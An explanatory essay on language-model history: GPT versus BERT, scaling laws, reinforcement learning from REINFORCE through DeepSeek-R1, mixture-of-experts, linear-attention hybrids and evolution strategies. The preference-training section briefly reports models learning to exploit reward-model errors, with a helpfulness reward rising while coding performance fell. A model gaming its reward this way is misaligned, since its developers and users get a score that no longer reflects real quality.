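where $L_k$ is the loss on one kind of prediction and $w_k$ is how often that kind comes up. A larger model has room for rarer patterns, as in the long-tail explanation of scaling laws, and also for harder calculations. Wei concedes that many predictions teach nothing so useful, such as whether a comma comes next, and he calls his explanation of why size helps "hand-wavy".

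In June 2018 OpenAI released the model later known as GPT-1, a Transformer with 117 million parameters pretrained on about 7,000 unpublished books. Radford and colleagues then fine-tuned it, continuing its training on labelled examples of each task, and it beat the best published results on 9 of 12 tasks. They also tried the model on several tasks without fine-tuning and found that its performance rose steadily during pretraining, which was weak evidence in favour of a larger run.

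Four months later, Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google released BERT, which fills in blanks. GPT and BERT are both Transformers, but they differ in what each position in the text can use. GPT learns by minimising

$$-\sum_t \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

and each position can use only the words before it. For BERT, a random set $M$ of about 15% of the tokens is blanked out, and the model minimises

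$$-\sum_{i \in M} \log P(w_i \mid \text{all tokens outside } M)$$

using the words on both sides. In "The bank rose steeply from the river", GPT processes "bank" before it has any hint that this is not a financial institution. BERT can use "river" straight away.

That is an advantage when the whole text is available and the task is to classify it or find something in it, and the leading benchmarks consisted of such tasks. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the version of BERT that matched GPT-1 in size averaged 79.6, compared with 75.1 for GPT-1. A larger version with 340 million parameters reached 82.1. BERT had also trained on more text, including Wikipedia, but Devlin and colleagues compared the two training methods on the same data. On SQuAD, where a model must mark the answer to a question in a passage, their smaller model scored 87.9 when it learned by filling in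 blanks and 77.8 when it learned by predicting the next word.

Anyone who used these results to choose a research direction in 2019 would have chosen BERT, and most of the field did. The results were correct, but the benchmarks didn't measure what a left-to-right model does more naturally, because every task came with labelled examples for fine-tuning and required only a label or a short span of text. A left-to-right model can write text one word after another, and it can attempt any task that someone can phrase as a text to continue, without new training. BERT learned to fill in scattered gaps in a finished text, so it has no comparably direct way to produce a long answer. GPT also gets a training signal from every token in a passage, compared with about 15% of tokens on each pass for BERT.

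Nobody has published a BERT the size of GPT-3, so these results don't show that one design overtook the other as models grew. The closest thing to a controlled test is a 2022 comparison by Thomas Wang and colleagues, who trained models of about 5 billion parameters with different designs and objectives. Models trained on left-to-right prediction did best on new tasks straight after pretraining. But after further training on many labelled tasks, the best models were those that had learned by filling in blanks, with a view of the whole input. The ranking depended on how the researchers intended to use the model, and the field had been misled in 2019 mainly by how it measured success.

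### GPT-2, the scaling laws and GPT-3

OpenAI kept the left-to-right design and made it larger.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Pretraining text | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | about 7,000 books | mainly fine-tuning |
| BERT (large) | October 2018 | 340 million | books and Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words | fine-tuning |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages | no examples, no fine-tuning |
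| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | up to a few dozen examples in the prompt |

GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on any of them, but it was a poor all-round system. Its French-to-English translations scored 11.5 on BLEU, compared with 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations, and its summaries of news articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Radford and colleagues described its performance on many tasks as far from usable. The case for a larger model was that results improved with size across the four models they trained, and that even the largest still underfitted its training text, meaning it could have learned more from the same pages. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of deep learning, argued that GPT-2 wrote fluently without understanding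 what it wrote about, and gave examples of it failing at simple everyday reasoning.

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws that forecast how much a language model's loss would fall as it was scaled up. They found that loss had fallen smoothly over seven orders of magnitude in compute, though later work corrected part of their analysis. By their exponent, a hundredfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about a fifth. The law did not predict what a model with that lower loss would be able to do. GPT-3, which took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train, was a bet that lower loss would make the model more capable.

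Tom Brown and colleagues reported that the loss followed the forecast trend for two more orders of magnitude, with only small deviations. They also found that GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. With examples, it answered 71% of the questions on a trivia test, compared with 64% without them, and solved two-digit additions almost perfectly. Larger models gained more from the examples than small ones did, so an experiment on small models would have underestimated the value of putting examples in the prompt.

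GPT-3 was still not impressive by the field's usual measure. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, it scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. A fine-tuned BERT, about 500 times smaller, scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned model scored 89.0. Brown and colleagues conjectured that a model of GPT-3's size that could use the text on both sides of a word would do better at fine-tuning. GPT-3's more important result, which leaderboards didn't measure, was that one set of parameters handled dozens of tasks without retraining.

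Sceptics in 2020 had objections that did not depend on how well the models scored. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what the words refer to. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, compared scaling up language models to building high-altitude aeroplanes to get to the Moon. An aeroplane can keep breaking altitude records without getting there, so a smooth trend in loss does not refute his objection.

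### The dispute in 2026

Transformer, an AI news outlet, reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that language models now carry out many long and complicated tasks without human oversight, and that there is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working. Developers now supplement next-word prediction with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. Most of the models' knowledge still comes from pretraining. Their abilities are good evidence that next-word prediction is a useful foundation, but they don't show how capable the models would be with prediction alone.

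LeCun still holds that scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI. He left Meta in 2025, and his new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models, which learn to predict the consequences of actions. His approach compresses what it observes into an abstract summary that leaves out unimportant details, and makes predictions within that summary instead of predicting every word or pixel. Sutskever, who worked on every model from the sentiment network to GPT-3, also wants something new. He has said that the "age of scaling" ran from 2020 to 2025 and that research is now needed again.

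Part of the objection concerns how much data models need. A teenager can learn to drive in about 50 hours. Language models have read a great deal about driving and can't drive, and Waymo's driving system, which is not a language model, has covered more than 200 million miles. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), a speculative essay, treats the amount of data that networks need as a puzzle, because in narrow, like-for-like comparisons they seem to learn from small datasets about as well as people do. Another puzzle in the essay is that even GPT-2 appears to predict text better than people can, although people were far better at most tasks. This roughly fits GPT-2's score of 0.98 bits per character on Wikipedia text written in Shannon's 27 symbols, which is within the range Shannon had estimated for human readers on different text. If GPT-2 does predict text better than people, average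 loss is a poor guide to how close a model is to human ability, perhaps because people do better on the few words that matter most.

LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate. If each token has a chance $\varepsilon$ of taking an answer off course, an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. At an error rate of one in 10,000, a 10,000-token answer has about a 37% chance of staying correct. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. Models that check and revise their work break the second assumption, although Transformer reports that they are often still unreliable on long, multi-step tasks.

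The evidence is mixed on whether models trained to predict sequences learn how the world works. Researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that the network represented the board internally. A later study trained Transformers on driving directions in New York City. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but the map implied by their internal representations was full of impossible routes.

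LeCun's more specific predictions have been easier to check. In a 2022 interview he said that no model trained on text, however powerful, would learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. Within about a year, chatbots were answering questions about this correctly. His broader claim doesn't depend on any one example, and the people building the largest models don't dismiss it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, estimates a roughly 50% chance that human-level AI still needs one or two big new ideas.

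## Why did reinforcement learning on language models disappoint before it worked?

A model trained only to predict the next word learns to imitate its training text, including the mistakes. Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from the results of its own attempts instead. In the 2010s researchers used it to raise translation and summarisation scores by a few points, and critics doubted that the reward was responsible for even those gains. By 2025 a closely related algorithm had raised a language model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 16% to 78%. Reinforcement learning seems to have worked better mainly because the later model could already solve some hard problems before it began. It is less clear how much of that earlier ability came from compute and how much from different training data.

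### Learning from a score

The procedure is to give the model a prompt, sample an answer, score it, and adjust the parameters so that high-scoring answers become likelier. The simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. If the answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has score $r(y)$, the algorithm moves the parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

$$(r(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes $y$ more probable, and $b$ is a baseline, usually the average score. The update makes an answer more likely if it scores above $b$ and less likely if it scores below. The score can come from any rule that returns a number, as it can in evolution strategies, which score randomly altered copies of a model. But the algorithm can only reinforce answers that the model samples.

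### Starting from scratch

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) gave two reasons for trying reinforcement learning on text. First, a next-word predictor trains on sentences that people wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, so an early mistake can lead to text unlike anything it trained on. Second, its training minimises the loss on each word, while researchers judged whole translations by BLEU. With REINFORCE, the model trains on its own output, and BLEU can be the reward.

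Plain REINFORCE never converged in a reasonable time when it started from a random network. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{40}$ possible ten-word headlines, and nearly all of them are worthless. So Ranzato and colleagues first trained the network on human-written text, which reduced its perplexity from about 10,000 to about 50. They then used REINFORCE to train the last two or three words of each sentence, then a few more, until it covered the whole sentence.

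This raised German-to-English translation from 17.7 to 20.7 BLEU, and improved summaries and image captions by between one and three points. But a simpler method, which mixed some of the model's own predictions into its training input and used no reward, had already reached 20.1 on translation. The gains were also specific to the measure used in training. A summariser trained on ROUGE, another measure of word overlap, scored 5.8 on BLEU, below the ordinary model's 8.2.

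A year later, OpenAI began a more ambitious project, *Universe* (2016). It gave agents a thousand games and browser tasks, which they had to operate as a person would, by looking at the pixels on a screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. The goal was a single agent that could apply its experience to unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI wrote that researchers usually start agents from scratch and "let them twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials".

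That was enough for a game with frequent rewards. An agent learned a fast version of Pong in an hour and scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people scored −11. But on some browser tasks, reinforcement learning had trouble finding any reward, and OpenAI solved them by training agents to copy human demonstrations. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) presented a platform for such web tasks and concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

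Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) explained in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* that when one mistake can ruin a whole flight booking, an agent may never stumble on a successful sequence, and then it stops learning. If a task takes ten correct choices in a row, with ten options each time, an agent that picks at random succeeds on average once in ten billion attempts, so tens of millions of trials will probably produce no success. An agent built on a language model already has some idea of what a "Submit" button does. OpenAI later returned to the project with such an agent, and The Decoder reports that the computer-use part of ChatGPT agent was codenamed "World of Bits 2".

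### A reward that made no difference

Translation researchers avoided the worst of this problem because they started from trained models. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) found the training unstable but still reported the best published result on a Chinese-to-English benchmark. A year later, the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) described gains as hard to get on top of stronger systems, and cited a case in which human judges rated the translations no better despite a higher BLEU score.

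A few months before that survey, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) asked in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* whether the reward made any difference. They trained a German-to-English system with REINFORCE, which raised its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a constant reward of 1, regardless of what the system wrote, the score rose to 30.72.

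A constant reward can have this effect because it makes every sampled word slightly more likely. The model mostly samples words that already have high probability, so those words become even more probable, and that alone can raise BLEU. Choshen and colleagues also subtracted a baseline so that the average reward was zero. This normally speeds up REINFORCE, but here it stopped the learning altogether, which suggests that the gain had come from making every sampled word more likely.

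Choshen and colleagues ran simulations to find out when the reward could matter. If the correct word started as the model's second choice, REINFORCE moved it to first place within 100,000 steps. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, roughly the length of a real training run. In the real system, when the model's first choice was wrong, the correct word was in fourth place or lower about half the time. They concluded that reinforcement learning was likely to help only where the model was already nearly right.

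The 2019 experiments covered one language pair, and *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reopened the question. But a method that helps only when the model is nearly right should become more useful as models improve. Someone who treated the 2019 result as a final judgment on reinforcement learning for text would have missed that.

### Human preferences

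Part of the trouble was the use of rewards such as BLEU, which gives a good translation a low score if its wording differs from the human one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) based the reward on human judgments instead. It found that 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of a pretrained model's writing, but summarisation models trained with 60,000 comparisons mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The labellers, perhaps relying on simple rules of thumb, rated these summaries highly.

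People can't score millions of samples, so the method needs a reward model, a second network that predicts their judgments. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people pairs of summaries and trained the reward model to give each summary a score $r$, such that

$$\log \frac{P(\text{A is better})}{P(\text{B is better})} = r(A) - r(B)$$

A difference of 1 means a labeller would prefer A about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trained the model to write summaries with higher scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied this approach to GPT-3 and a broad range of written instructions. The resulting InstructGPT models had the same architecture as GPT-3 but followed explicit constraints more reliably.

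Preference training avoids the problem the web agents had. A reward model can rank two answers even when both are poor, so the language model gets some signal from the start. Still, preference training has sometimes hurt small models while helping large ones. The language model can also learn to exploit the reward model's errors, and more training compute makes this worse. In one of DeepSeek's later experiments, the reward for helpfulness kept rising while performance in programming contests fell.

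### Checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, a simple rule can often check the answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, showed how well a model could do after reinforcement learning had taught it to reason at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in detail.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the usual training on human-written solutions and rewarded responses only for a correct result and for keeping the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

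On the 2024 AIME, an invitation-only competition for American school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised its accuracy to 86.7%. For comparison, o1 scored 79.2%, and GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, scored 9.3%. R1-Zero's responses grew much longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent, although the reward did not depend on length or word choice.

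This training took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000. Most of the compute went into the base model. Pretraining its 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP by the $6ND$ rule, roughly ten times as much as GPT-3.

### How often a model has to succeed

DeepSeek's algorithm samples 16 responses to each question and compares them with one another. If response $i$ has reward $r_i$, the size and direction of its push are

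$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

If we ignore the reward for format, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If one response in 16 is correct, the update weights it by about +3.9 and each of the others by about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from that question.

A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt has a $1-(1-p)^{16}$ chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Each training step used 32 questions. If we assume for simplicity that all 32 are equally hard, the expected number of useful questions per step is $32\left(1-(1-p)^{16}\right)$.

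| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 16 attempts | Questions with a success, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 15% | 4.8 |
| 10% | 81% | 26 |

At a success rate of 0.1%, most training steps contain no correct answer. At 10%, about 50 times as many questions are useful.

A fairly small improvement in the base model can make that difference. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and any mistake spoils it. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves the problem in 0.08% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 90% of the time solves it in 12%. Researchers who tried reinforcement learning on the weaker model would correctly report that it does nothing for that model.

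The threshold is not sharp, because more sampling can make up for a weaker model. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 1,700 attempts per question give the same 81% chance of a success, which is roughly 100 times as many attempts. How best to allocate sampling compute is now a research subject of its own, as in *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026). Real training sets also mix easy and hard problems, so a model with a very low average success rate may still solve a few problems often enough to start learning. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, R1-Zero soon reached 90% to 95% accuracy on the three easiest levels. On the hardest level, it climbed from about 55% to 90% during training.

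### Was it compute?

DeepSeek's researchers first tried their method on a model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their responses grew longer, the models started to repeat themselves. The method worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek concluded that it depends heavily on the capacity of the base model.

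Its other experiments make a simple size threshold doubtful. Some used distillation, which here means training a smaller model to imitate about 800,000 samples that DeepSeek generated with R1, its finished reasoning model.

| Starting model | Further training | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | reinforcement learning, over 10,000 steps | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distillation from R1 | 72.6% |
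| Llama-3.1-8B | distillation from R1 | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | distillation from R1 | 28.9% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | reinforcement learning, about 10,000 steps | 22.3% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | ordinary instruction tuning | 7.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter model could reach at least 72.6%, but it reached only 47% through its own trial and error. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model not much larger than the one on which reinforcement learning had failed, reached 50% after distillation. So a model of about that size can make good use of long reasoning, but it seems to lack a practical way to discover that reasoning by sampling. Distillation still needs compute, because a much larger model had to discover the reasoning first.

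The results for Qwen2-Math-7B suggest that data matters too. It is as small as the model that failed, but it specialises in mathematics, and after reinforcement learning it scored nearly three times as high as its instruction-tuned version. It still scored far below R1-Zero, and the gain can't be credited to data alone, because specialised training also uses compute.

The pretraining data for base models had also changed. DeepSeek reports that V3-Base's data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many worked examples of reasoning, and web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may only have brought out a style of reasoning that the model had already learned in pretraining. DeepSeek tested part of this explanation with Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out a month before o1 and so could not have been trained on o1's reasoning. The test doesn't rule out that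 the model learned the style from worked solutions by people or earlier chatbots.

In the historical comparison, it is almost impossible to separate compute from data. Ranzato and colleagues' translation model learned from under 3 million words of English, while V3-Base learned from more than 5 million times as much text. Processing that text accounts for much of the growth in compute. For reinforcement learning, it makes no difference whether a higher initial success rate comes from more parameters, more text or more relevant text. Separating these causes would require two comparisons that DeepSeek did not make: one between base models with equal pretraining compute but different shares of worked solutions, and one between models with the same mix of data but different amounts of compute.

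### New abilities or better aim?

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. They found that the reasoning in the trained models' answers already appeared in samples from their base models. The range of problems a model could solve at all often narrowed as training went on. Six popular algorithms performed about equally well, and none came close to using the base model's full potential. Distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, could add new patterns of reasoning.

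Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, and training raises the success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only one.

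Choshen and colleagues had said something similar about translation, that training mostly promotes what the model already ranks highly. The gain still matters to a user who asks only once, because the average answer is better. Being limited to solutions the base model could write is also a weak limit, since a language model gives some probability to almost any text. A solution that turns up once in a trillion samples is out of reach in practice. The limit may also depend on the training method. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the training problems, can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

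The most direct evidence on scale comes from Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Performance followed an S-shaped curve in the compute $C$ spent on reinforcement learning:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting performance, $A$ the ceiling, $B$ the steepness of the curve, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute needed to reach half the possible gain. Curves fitted early in training predicted the later results of long runs well, including one of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning can therefore work on a model nearly as small as those on which DeepSeek's attempts had failed, so a fixed minimum parameter count can't be the whole explanation.

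Khatri and colleagues report that a larger mixture-of-experts model had a higher ceiling than a smaller model and matched the smaller model's score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. No amount of further training would get the smaller model past its ceiling, so the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value for higher scores. This is good evidence that the base model matters, but weaker evidence about size, since the two models also differ in design.

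Forethought considers it "rather likely" that this kind of reinforcement learning improves strongly with scale, but finds no conclusive evidence. Reinforcement learning comes after data selection, pretraining and often further training on selected text, and any of these earlier stages could cause a difference between two models. It may also help most on tasks unlike the training problems, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

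## What brought back mixture-of-experts, recurrence and evolution strategies?

Reinforcement learning on text began to work once researchers had better models to start from. Three older ideas that language-model researchers had mostly set aside have also returned. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. A recurrent layer keeps a running summary of the text in a fixed-size memory. Evolution strategies train a model by randomly altering its weights and comparing how the altered versions score. Growth in training compute directly helped bring back mixture-of-experts, but it contributed much less to the return of the other two.

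### Routing tokens to experts

In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton split a task among several small networks called experts. A gating network learned how much weight to give each expert for a given input. On a vowel-recognition task, the mixture needed about half as many passes through the data as a single network. But training ran every expert on every input, so each extra expert added computation.

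Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google changed this in 2017 by running only a few experts for each token. They placed layers with up to thousands of experts between the layers of an LSTM, and their largest model had 137 billion parameters. In a Transformer, the experts replace the feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. A small router gives each expert $i$ a score $s_i$ for the token $x$ and keeps the set $T$ of the highest-scoring experts. In a common version, the layer's output is

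$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a layer has eight experts with 10 million parameters each, and the router picks the two with the highest scores for each token. For one token, expert 3 scores 2.0, expert 6 scores 1.0, and the rest score lower. The layer's output is 0.73 times the output of expert 3 plus 0.27 times that of expert 6, and the other six experts are not run. The layer therefore uses only 20 million of its 80 million parameters for this token, but all eight experts have to stay in memory because the next token may need any of them.

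Two models from Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, show this trade of memory for computation. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token with a dense model, which uses all of its 6.1 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the mixture-of-experts model takes up 35 gigabytes of memory and the dense one about 12, but the mixture-of-experts model does only about a seventh as much computation per token.

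That trade-off suits a company that spreads a model over many large graphics cards better than someone with one small card. Routing was also hard to get right. An expert that does slightly better early in training receives more tokens, so it learns faster and then receives even more, while others go unused. The usual remedy is to add a term to the loss that penalizes uneven loads. The experts are also on different chips, so tokens have to be sent between them.

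In 2021, William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Shazeer introduced the Switch Transformer, which simplified the design by sending each token to a single expert. It used smaller starting weights to make training more stable, and reached 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V3, the model behind R1, instead used many small experts. In most of its layers, each token uses eight of 256 experts, plus one that every token uses. It balances the load mainly by raising or lowering each expert's score, with only a very small penalty in the loss.

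There was also published evidence that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models would not last. The 2022 study by Aidan Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens and predicted that dense models would win above about a trillion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) explains this by the longer training that mixture-of-experts models need before they become competitive. In Ant Group's comparison, too, the dense model's loss fell faster at first, and the mixture-of-experts model caught up only later in a run of a trillion tokens. A researcher with only enough compute for the first part of that run would have chosen the dense model.

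### Seven times or twenty?

Krajewski and colleagues estimate that a dense model needs 20 times as much compute to match a mixture-of-experts model trained with $10^{20}$ FLOP, and more than 40 times as much beyond $10^{25}$. Tian and colleagues estimate a gain of just over 7 times at $10^{22}$ FLOP. Forethought cites the 7 and the 20 as evidence that the advantage grows with compute. Both papers support that claim, but the gap between 7 and 20 understates their disagreement about the size of the gain, because the 7 is for the larger compute budget.

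A formula published by Tian and colleagues gives the same design a gain of only about 4.6 at $10^{20}$ FLOP, so the two estimates differ by a factor of more than four. The gain rises by about 26% with each tenfold increase in compute. These figures assume logarithms to base 10 for compute and base 2 for expert size, which reproduces their figure of 7.

Tian and colleagues attribute the gap partly to sparser routing, because the other group's models used one expert in 64 and their own base design used one in 32. But putting one in 64 into their formula raises the gain at $10^{20}$ only to about 5.5, so sparsity can't explain much of the gap. They also attribute it to tuning, because they chose the learning rate and batch size separately for each compute budget and say the other group used the same settings throughout. Mixture-of-experts models prefer larger batches than dense ones, so shared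 settings could easily favour one design.

Extrapolation probably matters as well. Krajewski and colleagues' largest model had 3.7 billion parameters, which works out to about 86 million used per token. Their fitted curves imply that the best model for $10^{20}$ FLOP would use roughly 700 million per token, about eight times as many. The factor of 20 follows from their published coefficients, but it describes models they did not train.

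Tian and colleagues also extrapolated, from runs of up to $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, but tested the prediction with the pair of models described above. After a trillion tokens each, the losses differed by about 0.01, and the mixture-of-experts model averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for the dense model. This was only one pair of models, and the match varied across tasks. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, the mixture-of-experts model scored 35.7 and the dense model 48.0. Both models trained on far more text than the Chinchilla results recommend for a dense model of that size, so a dense model with a better balance of size and data might have needed less compute to reach the same loss.

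The evidence therefore supports a gain of about 7 better than a gain of 20, but either would be large enough to explain why developers accept the extra memory. Tian and colleagues call mixture-of-experts a dominant architecture for scaling language models.

### Recurrence and the cost of long text

Recurrent networks fell out of favour for a different reason. An LSTM computes its state after each token from its state after the previous one, so a text of 4,096 tokens must be processed in 4,096 consecutive steps. This leaves most of a GPU's parallel hardware idle. Processing many texts at once uses more of the hardware, but each text still takes just as many steps.

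The Transformer removed this constraint in 2017. Its attention mechanism compares each token directly with all earlier ones, and during training it can do this for every position at once. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, from about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens to about 5 billion for 100,000.

At the lengths used in most training, comparing tokens adds a modest amount of computation. In Ant Group's dense model, which trained on sequences of up to about 8,000 tokens, it takes about 15% as much computation as multiplying by the weights. But when such a model writes its 100,000th token, the comparisons take almost four times as much computation as multiplying by the weights.

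Memory is often the tighter limit. A Transformer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every attention layer so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In the same dense model, these take about 115 kilobytes per token, so a text of 100,000 tokens takes about 11.5 gigabytes, nearly as much as the model itself. Each additional user with a text that long needs another 11.5 gigabytes.

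A recurrent layer has no such store, but it needed an update that could run in parallel. The solution was to make the update linear. If each step has the form $h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t$, then two steps combine into one of the same kind:

$$h_2 = a_2(a_1 h_0 + b_1) + b_2 = (a_2 a_1)\,h_0 + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

A computer can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For 4,096 tokens, this takes 12 rounds, plus a similar number to recover the states in between. An LSTM applies a nonlinear function to the state at every step, which prevents this shortcut.

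Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao released in December 2023, is a state-space model, a type of network built on linear updates of this kind. Its main new feature was that $a_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the current token, so the layer can keep some information and discard the rest. Gu and Dao reported that a Mamba model with about 3 billion parameters matched Transformers twice its size and generated text about five times as fast as a Transformer of similar size.

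Linear attention arrives at a similar layer from the other direction. It keeps the keys and values of attention but adds them all into one matrix of fixed size, $S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$, where $k_t$ is the key and $v_t$ the value. To look something up, the layer multiplies the matrix by a query vector. This has an obvious defect. If the text stores 3 under some key and later stores 5 under the same key, a lookup returns 8. Gated DeltaNet, published by Songlin Yang and colleagues in December 2024, corrects this by erasing before it writes:

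$$S_t = \alpha_t\,S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

Here $\beta_t$ controls how completely the new value replaces the old one, and $\alpha_t$ lets the whole memory fade. With $\beta_t = 1$ and a key of length 1, the lookup returns 5.

Even so, a matrix of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long document, and purely recurrent models have trouble repeating an exact name or number from far back. Developers therefore built hybrids of recurrence and attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of full attention, and Alibaba kept the combination for Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Moonshot AI used the same ratio in Kimi Linear in October 2025 and reported that the design cut the store of keys and values by up to 75% and generated text up to six times as fast at a context length of a million tokens.

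MiniMax, another Chinese developer, released a hybrid model in January 2025 with linear attention in seven of every eight layers, but returned to full attention for its M2 model in October. Its team explained that the hybrid had looked just as good on the benchmarks of the time, but that weaknesses in multi-step reasoning appeared at larger scale. Linear attention may thus be an example of a technique that reduces compute with no apparent loss of quality in small experiments but causes problems in larger models, although other teams' choices suggest that this depends on the details.

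Demand for recurrent layers came mainly from people using language models on longer text. Reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, and agents read whole collections of files. A recurrent layer's memory stays the same size as the text grows, which also makes it easier to run many copies of a model together. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) used recurrent language models for this reason.

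### Training by random changes

In the 1960s Ingo Rechenberg optimised designs by making a random change and keeping it if the result was better. Modern evolution strategies make many random changes and combine them all. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights. Each of $N$ copies adds its own random noise $\sigma\epsilon_i$ to every weight, and then earns a score $R_i$ on the task. The update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\frac{Z_1\epsilon_1 + Z_2\epsilon_2 + \cdots + Z_N\epsilon_N}{N}$$

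where $Z_i$ is how many standard deviations copy $i$'s score lies above the average (negative if it lies below). With two copies that score 0.6 and 0.4, the values of $Z$ are +1 and −1. The weights move towards the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt. REINFORCE also learns from a score, but it gets variety by sampling different answers from one model, while evolution strategies get it from different models. They also need no backpropagation, which saves memory and allows any kind of score.

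Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2017 that evolution strategies could compete with reinforcement learning on Atari games and simulated robots. Each computer could regenerate the others' noise from shared random seeds, so they only had to exchange scores. With 1,440 processor cores, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in ten minutes. But the method needed more data than reinforcement learning, and the networks had at most a few million parameters. Later papers give the population size as either 1,440 or 10,000.

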